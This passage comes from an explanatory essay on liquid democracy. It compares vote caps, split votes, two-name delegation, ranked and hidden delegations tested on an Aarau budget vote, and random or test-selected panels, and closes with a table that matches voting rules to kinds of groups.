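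The positive result by Kahng and colleagues requires a similarly strict cap, which has to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of votes. That square root is 3.7 for a million votes and 4.6 for a billion. Strnad observes that voting under such a cap would resemble representative democracy, with many delegates who each hold a similar number of votes.

Butterworth and Booth rely on limits to spread votes, but these limits can't help if the votes go to 20 people who all trained under the same teacher.

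Caps are also easy to evade. Gölz and colleagues cite the LiquidFeedback developers' argument that members can ask a popular delegate how to vote and copy the ballot. The delegate then has as much influence as without the cap, but nobody can see it in the records.

### Splitting a vote among several delegates

Members could also divide their votes, so that they depend less on picking the right person. For a member who delegates without coordinating with others, Strnad recommends keeping a share of the vote and spreading the rest over every delegate who does better than guessing, in proportion to each delegate's log-odds of being right. This recommendation assumes that delegates' errors are independent.

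Zhang and Grossi show how a coordinator who knows everyone's competence could use split votes to reach the ideal weights. The coordinator calculates each member's ideal number of votes,

n × (the member's log-odds) / (the sum of all members' log-odds).

Members whose ideal number of votes is below one keep that fraction of their vote and give away the rest. The members whose ideal number is above one receive what is given away, in proportion to how far their number exceeds one. This closes the gap that whole-vote delegation left in the earlier five-voter example, but it requires knowing each member's ideal number, and a group unsure of its experts lacks that information.

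Without a coordinator, letting members split their votes may change nothing. Zhang and Grossi examine voters who each want their own vote to end up with the most accurate person possible. If one member is clearly the best, everyone gives that member their whole vote, and nobody has a reason to split it. A large group that would otherwise be nearly certain to decide correctly is then only as accurate as that one person.

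Splitting helps such voters when several people are tied for best. Suppose five of seven members have a competence of 0.8 and the other two want to delegate to them. With whole votes, two of the five end up with two votes each, and the group is right 92.7% of the time. If the two instead split their votes equally among the five, each of the five casts 1.4 votes, and the group is right 94.2% of the time. In the published version of their paper, Zhang and Grossi also simulated voters on random networks who were more likely to choose better delegates. Split votes made these groups more accurate than majority voting only under specific conditions.

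Split votes can also spread knowledge if everyone can see them. Suppose Anna knows that Ben's competence is 0.7, and Ben knows that Carla's is 0.8. If Ben gives Carla 1.64 times the share he keeps, Anna can work out Carla's competence without having met her. Strnad proves that a group can find everyone's ideal weight this way and reach the best decision within three rounds, as long as a chain of such acquaintances connects all its members. The proof assumes that members know their acquaintances' competences exactly and split their votes honestly, and nobody in the experiments on choosing among acquaintances came close to meeting these conditions.

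The main drawback of splitting votes is that delegates become harder to hold accountable, because a vote that passes through several people who each split it can end up in dozens of hands. It is also unclear whether members would ever stop rearranging their votes. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) notes that ordinary liquid democracy often has no stable set of choices, and develops a version with split votes that always has one.

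### Naming two acceptable delegates

Gölz and colleagues ask each member to name two people they would accept as delegates. The system then gives the member's whole vote to whichever of the two would leave the most powerful delegate with fewer votes. Members need to know two suitable people, but not how many others have chosen them.

A second name has a surprisingly large effect. In the researchers' model, votes build up as in the copying example earlier. If half of the members delegate and each names one person, the first member's expected total grows tenfold, to 1,128 votes, as the group grows from 10,000 to a million. If each names two people, the largest total is, with near certainty in a large group,

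log₂(ln n) + a bounded amount,

where n is the size of the group. Between 10,000 and a million members, the first term rises only from 3.2 to 3.8.

A second name helps only if the system chooses between the two names in a way that balances the votes. In simulations, choosing by coin toss left votes about as concentrated as when members named one person. A third name added little. The benefit persisted when new members were somewhat more likely to name popular people. But when popularity mattered so much that 99% of delegators named the same person twice, the system had almost no choices to make and could not balance the votes.

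*The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies a related system that can ask reluctant members to vote so that everyone is represented at the lowest cost. If each member names at most one acceptable delegate, a computer can quickly find the best arrangement under a cap on votes or a limit on the length of chains. If members name more, most versions of the problem are computationally hard. This may matter little in practice, since Gölz and colleagues easily found the best assignments for simulated groups as large as any that has used liquid democracy.

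Gölz and colleagues measured only how concentrated the votes became, not whether decisions improved. Spreading votes doesn't necessarily improve decisions, because the system may pick the worse judge of the two people named. The researchers also had no data on real delegations, because the Pirate Party's privacy rules prevented it from sharing its records.

### Backup delegates, fallback ballots and hidden counts

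Votes can also be wasted when a delegate never votes or when delegations form a loop. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that let members rank delegates, so that a vote can move to the next delegate if the first fails.

Li and Pournaras also let members submit their own fallback ballot, which counts if all their delegates fail. They encrypt all delegations until voting ends, so nobody can see who is popular and copy other members' choices. After the vote, everything becomes public and anyone can check the count.

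The researchers tested this on a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents distributed points among local projects with a budget of 50,000 francs. Nobody delegated in the real vote. The researchers gave an expertise score to each of the 222 voters who had also answered surveys. Self-rated understanding of local politics and confidence in discussing it made up 60% of the score, and ties to the town and its officials made up the rest. In the test, the top 10% became delegates, the next 40% voted directly, and the bottom 50% either abstained or delegated.

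The simulated members didn't look for competence. They were more likely to choose delegates of a similar age and political position, and twice as likely to choose someone from their own district, other things being equal. To model copying, the researchers multiplied each delegate's chance of being chosen by

(1 + delegations already received)^h,

where h is zero if the delegations are hidden. Nobody has measured h for delegation, so they tried values up to 1.5, based on other online networks, and sometimes higher ones.

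They then assumed that 30% of the delegates fail to vote, either at random or because an attacker targets the most popular ones. The table shows the share of all ballots that the group loses when delegations are hidden.

| Rule | Random failures | Most popular delegates fail |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| Ranked delegates | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| Ranked delegates and a fallback ballot | 2.7% | 2.7% |

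The last row assumes that every delegator has filled in a fallback ballot, so the only lost votes are those of the failed delegates themselves, about 3% of the group (30% of 10%). But having to fill in a ballot removes much of the reason to delegate. As fewer delegators do so, the loss rises steadily towards that of ranked delegates alone.

Copying made the losses worse. With h at 1.5, the most popular delegate's share of first choices rose from 14% to 64%, and the single-delegate system lost about half of all ballots to targeted failures. Li and Pournaras cite randomised experiments showing that visible popularity attracts further support, so hiding the counts may well help. Their simulations can't establish how much it would help, because Li and Pournaras assumed that voters don't copy each other when delegation is hidden.

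The study measures accuracy by agreement with a direct vote by all 222 people, not by agreement with correct answers. The score is the share of pairs of projects that come out in the same order as in that vote. Direct voting by everyone therefore scores 1 by definition, and delegation can only recover accuracy lost when people abstain.

| Aarau, using the town's own voting rule | Agreement with full turnout |
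|---|---|
| Bottom half abstains | 0.847 |
| Bottom half delegates, and delegates vote as they personally prefer | 0.825 |
| Bottom half delegates, and delegates cast their supporters' average ballot | 0.908 |

Delegation was slightly harmful when delegates followed their own preferences. The abstainers were about ten years younger than the rest, and their favourite projects, including a free clothes exchange, lost out because the older delegates gave them few points. Delegation helped when each delegate cast the average of the ballots in their group, but they couldn't do this under hidden delegation because they wouldn't know who their supporters were.

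Across 20 other city budget votes, delegates who followed their own preferences made no difference in the median case, and the changes ranged from a 14% fall to a 3% rise. On 34 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans, they changed one majority for the worse. These results are evidence about representation, but they don't show whether hidden or ranked delegation would help a group find out if its wiring is safe.

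### Subjects, expiry, recall and records

Delegating by subject is the best supported of the simpler protections. Political experts' calibration in their own field was only loosely related to their calibration elsewhere, so a member who trusts a neighbour on wiring has little reason to give her a vote on the lease. The drawback is that each member has a shorter record in each subject. On 40 questions about one subject, a member with a competence of 0.7 outscores one with 0.6 about 80% of the time. If the group divides the 40 questions evenly among four subjects, the chance falls to 59% in each subject.

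Expiry dates on delegations would make members choose again from time to time, which should help if a delegate's knowledge goes out of date. None of the experiments or platforms described here tests this. Some members would also lose their say by forgetting to renew, and others might renew without thinking.

On most platforms, members can recall their votes at any time, but they have to notice a mistake first. Gölz and colleagues point out that a delegate can do serious damage before supporters react. On Uniswap, members didn't visibly move their delegated votes while proposals were open. Google Votes gave members a better chance to react by telling them, before an issue closed, how their delegate had voted, although its designers didn't measure how often members changed a vote as a result.

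Published records can help or harm, depending on what they contain. A list of past votes reveals a delegate's preferences, and a count of supporters encourages voters to copy one another. The forecasting studies support only one kind of record, scores on questions with known answers. A group could publish those scores and hide the number of supporters until after the vote, but nobody seems to have tested that combination.

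### Handing the decision to a panel

A group can also give the decision to a few members, each with one vote. This limits how much harm any one of them can do, but it discards everyone else's judgment.

A group can draw a panel at random without knowing who is competent. Strnad notes that if the group draws a new panel for each decision, nobody can know in advance whom to bribe, and members have more reason to study because each vote matters more. In a group of 101 with a competence of 0.6, direct voting is right about 98% of the time and a random panel of 11 only about 75%. If studying raises the panel's competence to 0.75, it is right about 97% of the time, and the other 90 members are spared the work. But if the best-informed members are too busy to serve, the panel will start out less competent than the group average.

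Choosing the panel by test scores makes more sense when many members share a mistake. In the earlier example of a 101-member cooperative, where 60 members had seen only the new sockets, direct voting was right about 68% of the time. A panel of 11 drawn from the 41 who had seen the old cable would be right about 92% of the time if its members' errors were independent. To identify those 41 members, the group would need a test that includes misleading cases, since the other 60 might do just as well on ordinary ones.

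### Matching a rule to a group

The table below matches common situations to rules. These matches are based mainly on the calculations and laboratory results above, because no working group has compared the rules on questions with known answers. The matches assume that most voters are right more than half the time, except where members share a misleading source.

| Group size | Known records | Information | Stakes | Rule | Reason |
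|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | Mostly separate | Any | Direct voting | The group can't tell an expert from an ordinary member, and one delegation to an ordinary member already lowers accuracy. |
| Small | Long, with one member far ahead | Mostly separate | Moderate | Limited delegation, with one or two members agreeing to delegate | The first delegated vote brings most of the gain and less than half of the possible loss. |
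| Any | None, but several members know they would be guessing | Mostly separate | Low or moderate | Abstention by those members | Their votes add only noise, and nobody has to identify an expert. |
| Large | None or short | Mostly separate | Any | Direct voting | Independent errors largely cancel out, so one good delegate adds almost nothing and a powerful bad one can decide the result. |
| Large | Long, with many members ahead of the rest | Mostly separate | Moderate | Limited delegation by subject, with a low cap and two acceptable names | Votes move to better judges without giving any of them much power. |
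| Large | None | Available to anyone who has time to study it | High | Randomly drawn panel | A few people can study the question properly, and nobody can lobby them before the draw. |
| Any | Long, including misleading cases | Most members rely on the same misleading source | High | Panel selected by test scores, with members who use different sources | More votes would repeat the same mistake, while the test finds people who can recognise it. |
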